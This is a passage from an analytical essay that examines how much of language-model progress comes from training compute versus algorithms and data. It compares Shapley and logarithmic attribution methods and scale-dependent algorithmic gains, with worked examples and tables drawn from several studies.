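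Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and I think it overstates the problem. The experiments measure how fast the reducible loss falls, but Ho and colleagues' formula has no irreducible loss, so its exponent describes the whole loss. If a model's loss is 2.5 and the irreducible loss is 1.9, the reducible part is only 24 percent of the total, and an exponent of 0.37 for the reducible loss would appear as 0.09 for the whole loss. Leaving out the irreducible loss shrinks the yearly coefficient by the same proportion, so the rate of algorithmic progress, which is the ratio of the coefficient to the exponent, would hardly change.

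Ho and colleagues tested a version with a floor and found similar exponents, but the test is inconclusive because that version put the floor at zero for WikiText-103 and below zero, which is impossible, for WikiText-2. Their explanation for the low exponents is that most of their models were trained with between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, a range in which it is hard to tell a steep scaling law from a shallow one.

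There is also some evidence for the opposite bias. The 6-fold yearly growth in efficiency from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* comes from comparing models within the same family. An appendix instead pools all models with known training compute. The researchers expect pooling to overstate the effect of compute, because models with more compute also tend to have better algorithms. The two pooled estimates of efficiency growth are indeed lower, at 3.5-fold and 2.7-fold. With fivefold growth in training compute, they would raise the compute share from 47 percent to 56 or 62 percent.

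This comparison suggests that pooled data can make compute look more important than it is. It doesn't directly test Whitfill's theorem, and it uses a broad scale of benchmarks, unlike the language study.

Anson Ho, the first author of the language study, has since acknowledged much of the general problem. He writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that existing estimates depend on limited observational data and "dubious statistical assumptions", and that relaxing some of these assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Whitfill suggests replacing observational data with experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding something that changed developers' compute without affecting their algorithms.

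### What later estimates change

Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and judged performance only by how well models predict text. They left out improvements made after pre-training, such as fine-tuning and prompting a model to reason step by step. Later studies use broader measures, and most give compute a smaller share than the top of the 60 to 95 percent range.

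One example is the 56 percent for compute in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. The time professionals need for a task falls by 0.083 a year on a logarithmic scale, of which growth in compute explains 0.048. (These rounded figures would give 58 percent.)

*The Price of Progress* (2025) uses prices instead of training records. It measures how quickly the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls, then divides out the fall in hardware prices. To limit the effect of competition between sellers, it includes only open models, whose weights anyone can download. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3-fold a year. This is close to the language study's figure, but it reflects the cost of running models rather than training them, so the agreement is only weak confirmation.

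The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at successive models that reached a given capability level with less training compute than any earlier model. It fits a trend for each level and averages the trends, using weights the analyst chose by judgement. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level falls about 60-fold a year, halving every two months.

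At that rate, compute's logarithmic share would be only 28 percent if training compute grows fivefold a year. But the 60-fold figure is for matching a capability that an earlier model had, which is often easier than reaching it first, for example because of distillation. The Shapley studies compared models that were mostly close to the best of their time, so the 60-fold rate can't be used to correct their shares directly.

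## Why do the methods give different compute shares?

In the running example, compute grew 10,000-fold, algorithmic efficiency grew 100-fold, and we know all four cells exactly. The methods still give compute shares between 50.5 and 80.4 percent:

| Compute share | What is divided | How the overlap is assigned |
|---|---|---|
| 80.4% | Reduction in reducible loss | Compute first |
| 50.7% | Reduction in reducible loss | Algorithms first |
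| 65.5% | Reduction in reducible loss | Average of the two orders (Shapley) |
| 66.7% | Effective compute, in factors of ten | No overlap, so any order |
| 50.5% | Effective compute itself | Average of the two orders (Shapley) |

The example contains no measurement error, so this range comes entirely from the unit used to measure the outcome and the rule for dividing the overlap between compute and algorithms. Published studies also differ in which factors they include, which models or dates they compare, and what they count as an algorithm.

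### The unit of the outcome

In the check that Erdil and Besiroglu made of their unit, algorithms' share from AlexNet to BiT-L was 39.9 percent in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of correct to incorrect answers) and 40.8 percent in accuracy. None of the 11 algorithm shares in their table moved by more than 1.4 points. (The log-odds row for BiT-L adds up to only 98.6 percent. Its data share is the same 12.1 percent as in the accuracy table, which looks like a copying error.)

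The choice between accuracy and log-odds hardly mattered here because the classifiers improved by a modest factor. AlexNet got about 1.7 answers right for each wrong one, and BiT-L got about 7, a fourfold rise. Over that range, the two units are close to proportional.

A general formula shows when the unit does matter. If the outcome is proportional to effective compute raised to some power p, compute's Shapley share is

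½ + (g_C^p − g_A^p) / [2 ((g_C × g_A)^p − 1)]

where g_C and g_A are the growth factors of compute and efficiency. When p is close to zero, this is nearly the logarithmic share, 66.7 percent in the example. As p rises, the share moves towards 50 percent. Reducible loss has p = −0.1 and changes fourfold, which gives 65.5 percent. The time horizon has p = 0.62 and changes 5,000-fold, which gives 52.7 percent.

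The vision check would also have given a different result if accuracy had come close to the test's maximum score. Suppose accuracy rose from 60 to 99.9 percent, and compute supplied two thirds of the rise in log-odds whether it was added before or after the algorithmic improvements. Compute's Shapley share of the rise in accuracy would then be 58 percent, nine points lower than its share of the rise in log-odds.

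### The order or the average

Reversing the order moves compute's share by 29.7 points in the example. Averaging removes the dependence on order, but there is more than one way to average. The Shapley value and the log-mean formula differ by only 1.2 points for reducible loss, but for the time horizon in minutes they give compute shares of 52.7 and 66.7 percent, respectively.

We can estimate how much the order matters in the language study. The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted has one term for parameters and one for training text, and nearly all of the yearly trend is in the text term. Between the 2012 RNN and GPT-3, which their table dates to 2021, nine years of algorithmic progress multiply the text term by 0.71. The additional text gets 26.0 percent of the credit and algorithmic progress gets 24.4 percent, so the additional text must have multiplied the term by almost the same factor,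 about 0.69.

If the payoff is loss, the parameter term gets the same credit in every order because it doesn't interact with anything else in the formula. Only the effects of text and algorithms overlap. Scaling, meaning more parameters and more text, would therefore get about 81 percent of the credit if it came first and 72 percent if it came last. The published share is 76.2 percent.

### The list of factors

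When effective compute itself was the payoff, compute's share ranged from 37.0 to 66.7 percent depending on how finely we divided the factors.

The list of players matters much less when progress is measured in accuracy. Take the vision formula and a model that appeared seven years after AlexNet, with 10,000 times the compute and 100 times the images. Algorithms get 42.7 percent if compute, images and algorithms are three separate players, and 42.5 percent if compute and images are combined into one.

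Compute's share depends on whether "compute" includes the images. In this example, compute gets 47 percent alone and 57 percent with the images. The vision study's headline numbers count data separately, but the language study's 60 to 95 percent for compute includes additional text. The fairer comparison is with the vision study's combined share for compute and data, which is 29 to 75 percent.

### The endpoints

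Suppose again that in the first half of the running example's period, compute grew 1,000-fold and efficiency about 3-fold, and that in the second half compute grew 10-fold and efficiency 32-fold. Compute's logarithmic share is 86 percent for the first half, 40 percent for the second and 66.7 percent for the whole period, and each figure is correct for the dates it covers.

The same thing happens in the language study. Ho and colleagues give the following shares for GPT-3, with three different starting points:

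| Starting model | Scaling | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) | 76.2% | 24.4% |
| LSTM (2016) | 89.9% | 10.3% |
| Transformer (2018) | 92.8% | 7.4% |

As in the vision study, the shift comes from faster growth in compute, since the formula assumes constant yearly algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues tested whether the pace of algorithmic progress had changed by comparing doubling times before and after each of several cutoff years. They found clearly faster progress after the start of 2017 but only slight differences for the other cutoffs, and they don't consider this strong evidence of a speed-up.

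Comparing two named models also measures something somewhat different from following a trend. A trend in frontier compute follows the largest training runs of each year, while the earlier model in a pair may be a small academic network and the later one among the largest in the world.

### Is better data an algorithm?

Most studies count better training text as algorithmic progress, and researchers disagree about how much of the measured progress comes from data.

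Known algorithms seem too weak to explain the measured gains. In small-scale experiments, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a factor of 10 of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain. Much of the rest may come from algorithms whose advantage grows with compute, but better data could also explain it.

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) proposes dividing progress among compute, algorithms and data, and argues that a large part of what is called algorithmic progress comes from data. Millidge bases this view on experience and admits to having no detailed evidence. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho calls it the best argument he knows for his own view that most of the improvement comes from better data. Ho points out that developers have moved from raw web text to filtered and often synthetic text, and that they spend billions of dollars on data.

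He thinks distillation and synthetic data are the strongest part of the case. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the larger BERT with 3 percent of BERT's training compute. The gain is more than thirtyfold only because the count omits BERT's own training, so one could attribute it to uncounted compute as easily as to data.

Ho also has doubts about the data explanation, because some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress.

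The most direct experiment is Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models from scratch with combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, because loss can't be compared across different training texts. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest was worth a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was worth a 3.7-fold increase.

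Patel and Han describe this as 3.24 times more gain from data than from models, which is the ratio of the two multipliers. The ratio of their logarithms is only 1.9, so data accounts for 66 percent of the logarithmic sum and models for 34 percent.

The two gains also overlap. Multiplied together, they come to 44-fold, but the joint gain from 2019 to 2025 was about 15-fold (1.57-fold a year). Data's share of the joint gain therefore depends on the order, even in logarithms. It is 92 percent if data comes first, 52 percent if it comes last and 72 percent by the Shapley value.

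Patel and Han nevertheless conclude that the gains are mostly independent. A model that adds a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores across their grid of 49 combinations. But a model can fit the whole grid well on average despite a large shortfall in one corner, and the corner with the newest recipe and the newest text determines the joint gain.

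The results could be quite different for frontier models, which use roughly ten million times as much compute. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit most from careful filtering. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper that found filtering useful at small scale but harmful with enough compute. Patel and Han raise the same possibility. They also think the main value of better recipes was to make very large training runs possible, which small runs can't show.

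The choice of benchmark probably favours data too, since newer collections such as UltraFineWeb consist of text that a classifier picked out as useful. Models trained on the Pile, which has more code and legal text, did much worse on the same questions than models trained on the older OpenWebText.

Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026) divides the progress further, into improvements to the core learning algorithm, methods that allow longer context, optimisations for particular hardware, better data, and changes such as reinforcement learning that he thinks are hard to express as efficiency. He estimates that core algorithms, excluding the Transformer, have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year.

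As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about a six-hundredth of the cost. Byrnes roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to learning algorithms, 2.5 to optimisations and 8 to data. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 45 percent of the non-hardware gain, learning algorithms for 35 percent and optimisations for 20 percent. The four factors are guesses that multiply to the right total, and Byrnes says he is no expert in training language models.

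He also warns about double counting. Suppose a developer doubles its chips, the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60 to 40 percent, and engineers then restore it to 60. The number of operations has doubled. If someone also counts the engineers' work as a separate 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, effective compute appears to have tripled, and compute's logarithmic share drops from 100 to 63 percent. Byrnes suspects that an error of this kind inflates Anthropic head Dario Amodei's estimate of about 4-fold a year.

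Readers objected to both the numbers and the categories. The reply *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* disputed Byrnes's original estimate that optimisations could give a gain of up to 20-fold, because the share of chip capacity that large training runs use had varied less than twofold in six years. Byrnes later revised that estimate and now expects optimisations to have little visible effect from one year to the next.

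A commenter on the essay's LessWrong page argues that reinforcement learning and other post-training methods can be counted as efficiency, because a small model that has them can match a larger one that doesn't. Patel and Han's experiment leaves these methods out, and counting them would raise the share credited to algorithms.

We now recompute the logarithmic share with data quality as a third factor. In the table, we assume that training compute grew fivefold a year and that its effect is independent of the other two factors.

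| Source of the efficiency gain | Compute | Data quality | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, separate gains multiplied (44-fold in six years) | 72% | 18% | 10% |
| Patel and Han, joint gain (15-fold in six years), Shapley split | 78% | 16% | 6% |
| Ho and colleagues (3-fold a year), same Shapley split | 59% | 29% | 11% |

(Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.)

The last row is the least certain because it applies a split measured on multiple-choice questions to a rate measured on the prediction of Wikipedia text, where better data may help by a different amount. But it shows how much the classification of data quality matters. Compute's share is 59 percent whether data quality is a separate factor or part of algorithms. If data quality counts as a resource that developers buy, like chips, the share of resources rises to 89 percent. Algorithms get 41 percent if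 they include data quality and 11 percent if they don't.

### The gap inside the language study

Ho and colleagues' paper contains two different answers. The logarithmic calculation for 2014 to 2023 puts compute's share at 58 percent, or 62 percent with the paper's higher figure for compute growth. The Shapley calculation for the step from the RNN to GPT-3 puts scaling's share at 76 percent.

The classification of data doesn't explain this gap, because both calculations count more text with compute and better text with algorithms. The order can't explain it either, since scaling still gets 72 percent under the least favourable order.

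The unit explains a large part of the difference. We can see how much by applying logarithms to the same two models. Text and algorithms received nearly equal credit, which implies that both grew by similar factors in effective terms, so the only missing number is the growth in parameters. If parameters grew between 1,000-fold and 100,000-fold, scaling's logarithmic share is between 63 and 69 percent, whether the models are eight or nine years apart.

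| Calculation | Compute or scaling share |
|---|---|
| RNN to GPT-3, Shapley value | 76% |
| RNN to GPT-3, logarithms | 63–69% |
| Frontier trend 2014–2023, logarithms | 58% (62% with higher compute growth) |

So 7 to 13 points of the gap come from replacing the Shapley value with logarithms. The difference is only one point in the running example, where compute and algorithms affect loss through the same exponent. In the fitted formula, the exponents differ. Ten times the parameters lowers the parameter term by 17 percent, but ten times the effective text lowers the text term by only 7 percent, and nearly all of the algorithmic progress is in the text term. Logarithms count each factor of ten equally, while the Shapley value gives parameters more credit because they reduce loss more.

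The other 5 to 11 points (or 1 to 7, against the 62 percent) come from the endpoints and the rate of progress. Parameters multiplied by text grew at least 50-million-fold between the RNN and GPT-3, while the trend uses million-fold growth in compute. The difference is partly due to definitions, because dataset size doesn't include repeated passes over the data. The trend also uses a slower rate of algorithmic progress, taken from the median of many fitted formulas instead of the preferred one. The slower rate alone would raise compute's share by about three points, which offsets part of the effect of the slower growth in compute.

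Only rerunning the code would show how much of the 76 percent depends on the particular fit. Ho writes that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the algorithmic progress from the text term to the parameter term. The Shapley share depends on how the gain is divided between these terms, while the logarithmic share uses only the overall gain, which was more stable.

In a rough calculation where parameters grow 20,000-fold and both terms start at their reference values, the formula gives scaling a 78 percent share, close to the published figure. If the same yearly gain in effective compute acts on parameters instead of text, scaling's share falls to 60 percent. This is only a rough indication, because a real refit would change the other coefficients too.

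The effect of the payoff is also uncertain, because the conference paper describes its Shapley split as being in "linear space", which could mean loss or perplexity. Using perplexity would widen the gap between the orders. Whitfill also found a bug in the code, but Epoch AI says it changed the numbers very little.

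## What if an algorithm pays off only at large scale?

The running example assumes that the new algorithms have a 100-fold advantage on every budget, and the logarithmic split relies on that assumption. But some algorithms are scale-dependent, meaning that their advantage over older ones grows with compute. Such an algorithm may look no better than the old one in a small experiment but need a hundredth of the compute in a large one, so no single multiplier describes its advantage.

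### A second worked example

Suppose an old and a new algorithm reach the same reducible loss on the old budget, but the new one improves faster as compute grows:

old algorithm: R = C^−0.067

new algorithm: R = C^−0.093

Here C is compute as a multiple of the old budget. The exponents are the ones that Gundlach and colleagues measured for LSTMs and Transformers. If compute grows a million-fold, the four cells are:

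| Reducible loss | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Old compute** | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| **New compute (1,000,000×)** | 0.396 | 0.277 |

Compute alone lowers the loss by 0.604, the new algorithm alone does not lower it, and the two together lower it by 0.723. The interaction is therefore about +0.12, whereas it was negative in the running example.

| Method | Compute share | Algorithm share |
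|---|---|---|
| Loss reduction, compute first | 83.5% | 16.5% |
| Loss reduction, compute last | 100% | 0% |
| Loss reduction, Shapley value | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| Logarithm of effective compute | 72.0% | 28.0% |

For the last row, the old algorithm would need 213 million times the old budget to reach a loss of 0.277. That is 213 times the compute the new algorithm used, so the new algorithm counts as a 213-fold gain. Compute accounts for 6 of the 8.3 factors of ten.

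This row also adds compute first. If the algorithm is added first instead, it brings no gain on the old budget, so compute gets 100 percent of the credit in any unit, including loss and logarithms. Using logarithms therefore no longer removes the dependence on order.

The 72 percent is the ratio of the two exponents, 0.067/0.093, so it stays the same however much compute grows. The first-in share of the loss reduction rises from 74 percent if compute grows tenfold to 83.5 percent if it grows a million-fold.

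Dividing history into many small steps doesn't help much here either, because the switch from one algorithm to the other is a single step. If developers switched when compute had grown a thousandfold, the switch lowered the loss by 0.103 at that moment, and compute gets credit for the other 85.7 percent of the total reduction. If they switched at the start, compute gets all the credit.

### A gain that depends on the budget

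Gundlach and colleagues therefore replace the single multiplier with a function f(C). A model trained with the new algorithm and compute C/f(C) performs as well as one trained with the old algorithm and compute C. In the example, f(C) = C^0.28. The gain is 1 on the old budget, about 7 on a budget a thousand times larger and 48 on one a million times larger.

Both 48 and 213 measure the new algorithm's advantage at the new budget. The new algorithm needs 1/48 of that budget to match the old algorithm's performance, while the old algorithm needs 213 times the budget to match the new one's. The two numbers differ because the compute multiplier isn't constant across scales. Christiano's two ways of comparing chess engines can differ for the same reason.

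A scale-dependent gain makes the line steeper on a plot of capability against the logarithm of compute, instead of shifting it. In the notation of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, it raises the slope k instead of the intercept b. The researchers leave measuring such changes to future work. Their estimates of k for Meta's three model families don't rise steadily with each generation.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only while A is less than T. Suppose A and T both start at 1 and both grow 100-fold. New compute alone raises capability to 100, new algorithms alone leave it at 1, and the two together raise it to 10,000. Measured in logarithms, compute gets half of the gain if it is added first and all of it if it is added last.

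### Removing one innovation at a time

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They first ran ablations, replacing one component of a model with its older counterpart and measuring how much performance fell.

The test model was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The experiment measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all the versions could reach.

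| Newer choice, compared with the older one | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| Rotary position encoding instead of sinusoidal | 1.44× |
| Normalising before each layer's main operation instead of after | 1.87× |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Different learning-rate schedules | under 1.05× |
| AdamW optimiser instead of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67× |

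The activation function is the nonlinear step inside each layer, and position encoding gives the model information about word order. Normalisation rescales the numbers that pass between layers. The optimiser is the rule that adjusts the parameters during training.

Gundlach and colleagues also used the literature to estimate gains from improvements that were hard to test at this size. They allow about 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens, up to 3-fold for better data and 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token. With everything multiplied, the total at small scale is only about 76-fold, roughly 290 times smaller than the 22,000.

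### Do the gains multiply?

Multiplying the separate gains assumes that innovations don't interact. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer that reverts four components at once: the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Against an LSTM, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

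Their explanation is that the components of a modern model fit together. A Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so comparing it with a modern engine in that car exaggerates how much engines have improved.

An ablation measures a component's last-in gain, which is what it adds when it comes last. If the last-in gains of two components multiply to more than their joint gain, their interaction in logarithms is positive, so the components help each other. Patel and Han also found a product above the joint gain for recipes and texts, but they multiplied first-in gains, so their result means that the factors overlap.

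The size of the shortfall depends on how one analyzes the experiments. The 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many model sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7 for the modern Transformer over the Retro one, much closer to the predicted 3.55, and 5.9 for the modern Transformer over the LSTM.

### The LSTM and the Transformer at different scales

The main experiment compared how three designs improve with compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained modern and Retro Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, all on the same collection of web text. They then subtracted the estimated floor of 1.9 from each loss and fitted a power law to the best results from 10^16 FLOP upwards.

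| Design | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 0.067 |

The two Transformers scale almost identically, so the innovations made after 2017 shifted the curve without changing its slope. The optimiser also had little effect on the slope. The LSTM has a clearly flatter slope, which means that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute:

| Where the comparison takes place | Extra compute the LSTM needs |
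|---|---|
| Reducible loss of 3.4 | 7.9× |
| Reducible loss of 2.5 | 29× |
| Compute levels of 2017, by extrapolation | about 77× |

A Transformer needs about 10^15 FLOP to reach the first of these losses and about 3 × 10^16 to reach the second. The 7.9 is the same as in the test of combined innovations because a reducible loss of 3.4 plus the floor of 1.9 equals the threshold of 5.3.

Gundlach and colleagues compare their 77-fold gain with a 60-fold gain that they attribute to Ho and colleagues, but Ho and colleagues' median estimates for the Transformer were 7.2 and 9.6. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) has a closer match, with an estimate of 20- to 50-fold. It is based on translation results from the original Transformer paper, in which the base model trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP and did at least as well as a rival that took 7.7 × 10^19. A similar comparison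 with a larger model also informed the estimate.

### A recipe that matters only in large runs

A scale-dependent gain can come from changing how compute is divided between model size and training text, without a new architecture. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for this split that, with ten times the compute, increases the parameters 5.4-fold and the text only 1.9-fold. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow about equally, a rule called Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained.

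Gundlach and colleagues calculated what the change was worth by taking the fitted formula from Hoffmann and colleagues as the truth and spending the same compute according to each rule. Their formula gives these gains:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from switching to Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6× |
| 10^18 | 1.1× |
| 10^19 | 1.0× |
| 10^20 | 1.2× |
| 10^22 | 3.4× |
| 10^24 | 18× |

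At around 10^19 FLOP the older rule is as good as the newer one, so a developer working at that scale would have had no reason to change it. Larger runs under the older rule use too little text for their size. As compute grows, the part of their loss caused by too little text falls with an exponent of only about 0.076, while the whole reducible loss in a balanced run falls with an exponent of about 0.154.

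This calculation is about recipes, and nobody knows which recipes many historical models followed. It also uses the steeper exponent of 0.154, although the exponent for Gundlach and colleagues' own Transformers is 0.093.

### From 7.9-fold to 3,360-fold

To see how much of the historical gain these inventions explain, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for training budgets in 2023. The latest revision of the paper gives a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM:

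| Source | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer with Kaplan scaling | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| Innovations with a constant gain | 2.6× | 12% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the logarithmic gain. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have brought only about a 20-fold improvement, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over the same period.

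Ho and colleagues' total of 22,000-fold is 6.5 times Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360-fold, and data, tokenisers and many small innovations could account for the difference. The real gap may be larger, because Gundlach and colleagues' total covers 2012 to 2023 and Ho and colleagues' covers only 2014 to 2023. At the 2.83-fold yearly rate that Gundlach and colleagues quote for Ho and colleagues' study, eleven years would compound to about 93,000-fold, which is 28 times Gundlach and colleagues' total.

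The estimate has also come down to 3,360-fold. An early version gave more than 20,000-fold, at compute levels closer to 10^23 FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues' 2026 conference abstract still gave 6,930-fold for the same years as the 3,360-fold figure.

The total is unstable because it is extrapolated from a small difference between two slopes over many orders of magnitude. If the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents were 25 percent narrower or wider, with the curves anchored to the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP, the total would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, which includes Ho and colleagues' 22,000. If the coefficients of the power laws stay fixed instead, the range is 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. Gundlach and colleagues consider this second range less informative because fixing the coefficients also changes the losses they measured. The two scale-dependent changes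 account for most of the gain in every case.

The logarithmic shares vary less than the totals for algorithmic gains. Gundlach and colleagues assume that compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, or 5.5-million-fold over eleven years. If compute comes first, its logarithmic share is then 66 percent with the central total, and it ranges from 60 percent with the highest total (35,860-fold) to 72 percent with the lowest (485-fold).

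The order of the factors matters more than this. By the same trend, the 2012 budget was about 2 × 10^15 FLOP, and at that scale the algorithms of 2023 would have brought at most about a 20-fold gain. Compute's share is therefore at least 87 percent if it comes last, and roughly 77 percent by the Shapley value. These figures assume that the extrapolated total is correct, but they show that the gap between coming first and coming last in the made-up example also appears with measured exponents.

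### Progress compared with what?

In the second example, nobody invents anything after the switch to the new algorithm. Suppose compute grows a million-fold over ten years, and an analyst measures each year's model against the old algorithm. The measured gain rises from 1 to 213, so the analyst reports algorithmic progress of 71 percent a year. Measured against the new algorithm, progress is zero every year.

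Gundlach and colleagues make this point by comparing the same modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, trained on ever larger budgets, with two baselines. Relative to LSTMs, the models' efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year. Relative to dense Transformers, which use all of their parameters for every token, it doesn't grow at all, because the mixture-of-experts gain is assumed to be 2-fold at every scale.

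In Ho and colleagues' fitted formula, a better algorithm brings the same gain at every scale. If the gain actually grew with the compute budget, their yearly trend could reflect the growth of compute as much as new ideas. A logarithmic share calculated from that trend would then credit algorithms with gains that required both better algorithms and more compute.

The zero in this comparison is doubtful. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones grows with compute. At 10^22 FLOP, they predict a more than 7-fold gain for a design that uses 3.1 percent of its experts (the sub-networks that divide the work) for each token. To check this, they trained such a model with 0.85 billion active parameters. After training on the same trillion tokens,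 it slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters while using less than a seventh of the compute.

Some of this comes from design choices that developers worked out after 2023, the last year Gundlach and colleagues covered. If the 7-fold gain replaced their 2-fold one, their total would rise from 3,360 to about 11,800, and nearly all of that total would depend on scale.

### Do some gains shrink with scale?

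Sanderson and colleagues distinguish compute-independent advances, which bring similar gains at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which bring little or no gain until the compute budget is large. They classify layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way to calculate attention on graphics chips) as compute-independent. They classify the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models, sparse attention (which lets each token attend to only some of the earlier ones) and multi-query attention (which saves memory by sharing part of the calculation) as compute-dependent.

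They tested several of these in small GPT-style models of two sizes, training each for 50,000 steps. The table shows the gain in compute over the unmodified model, where a value below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
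| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two rows fit the idea of compute-dependent advances, but neither method got past break-even, so the experiment doesn't show a large gain at scale. Their true gains in the larger model may be higher than the values in the table, because both methods reached a lower loss there than the unmodified model, which by the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1.

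The first four rows fit the classification less well, because the supposedly constant gains shrank when the model doubled in size. The combined gain fell from 3.5-fold to 1.8-fold. The experiments covered only two model sizes and stopped after about a twelfth of the steps needed for convergence, so the drop may be noise, or these methods may mainly speed up early training. But if gains can shrink with scale as well as grow, a multiplier measured in small experiments can also overstate an algorithm's gain at the frontier.

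The gains in this experiment nearly multiply. Multiplying the three separate gains gives 3.65-fold for the smaller model and 1.92-fold for the larger one, slightly more than the measured combined gains of 3.48 and 1.80. Sanderson and colleagues added each method to a plain model instead of removing it from a modern one, which may be why they found so little interaction.

### How far do the small experiments reach?

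The evidence for scale dependence comes largely from small models. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics chips, and their estimate for 2023 extends the fitted curves by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's newsletter called a similar extrapolation in the paper's first version "heroic". The slopes could change with scale, and a fit to small runs would not reveal that.

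The extrapolation assumes that the power laws hold far outside the tested range. Their close fit within that range, where each explains at least 98 percent of the variation, is little evidence that they do.

The LSTM's slope is more worrying, because few people have tried to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every design, trying eight values at each of eleven model sizes, and checked that two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer ones. But they borrowed most other settings from earlier work on LSTMs, and these can matter a lot. When they removed the dropout that earlier researchers had recommended for LSTMs, one small model's loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. They acknowledge that thorough tuning at every scale could improve the LSTM's slope, since the field also took years to work out how to scale Transformers.

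The xLSTM, a modern relative of the LSTM that also reads text through a recurrent memory, does scale well. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with Transformers in 672 training runs on models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same compute across almost five orders of magnitude of compute, up to nearly 10^23 FLOP. The scaling exponents were almost equal, at 0.047 for the xLSTM and 0.050 for the Transformer when both trained on 22 tokens per parameter. Both are lower than Gundlach and colleagues' exponents, partly because Beck and colleagues fitted the whole loss without subtracting a floor.

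This doesn't show that a 2012 LSTM would have kept up. The xLSTM borrows from the Transformer, including its feedforward layers, and its developers ran the comparison themselves. Its advantage also depends on how much text a model processes at once, because the compute needed for a Transformer's attention grows with the square of the text's length. Beck and colleagues mostly used 8,192 tokens, and Gundlach and colleagues used 128. Still, the result makes it harder to blame the flat slope on recurrence itself. Some of the Transformer's measured advantage may come from a decade of work on the techniques used with it.

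Scale dependence also can't explain all recent progress. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test data or post-training methods such as reinforcement learning, and nobody has published a comparable curve of gain against compute for post-training.

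### What would happen if compute stopped growing?

Tillman's August 2026 notes for Forethought mainly compare efficiency gains with and without the growth in compute. Using the paper's first version, Tillman puts the gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400-fold if compute grows as it did, and at 155-fold if it stays at 10^18 FLOP. At fixed compute, efficiency doubles every 13 months instead of every 7. Even this slower rate is mostly due to the one-time switch from the LSTM to the Transformer.

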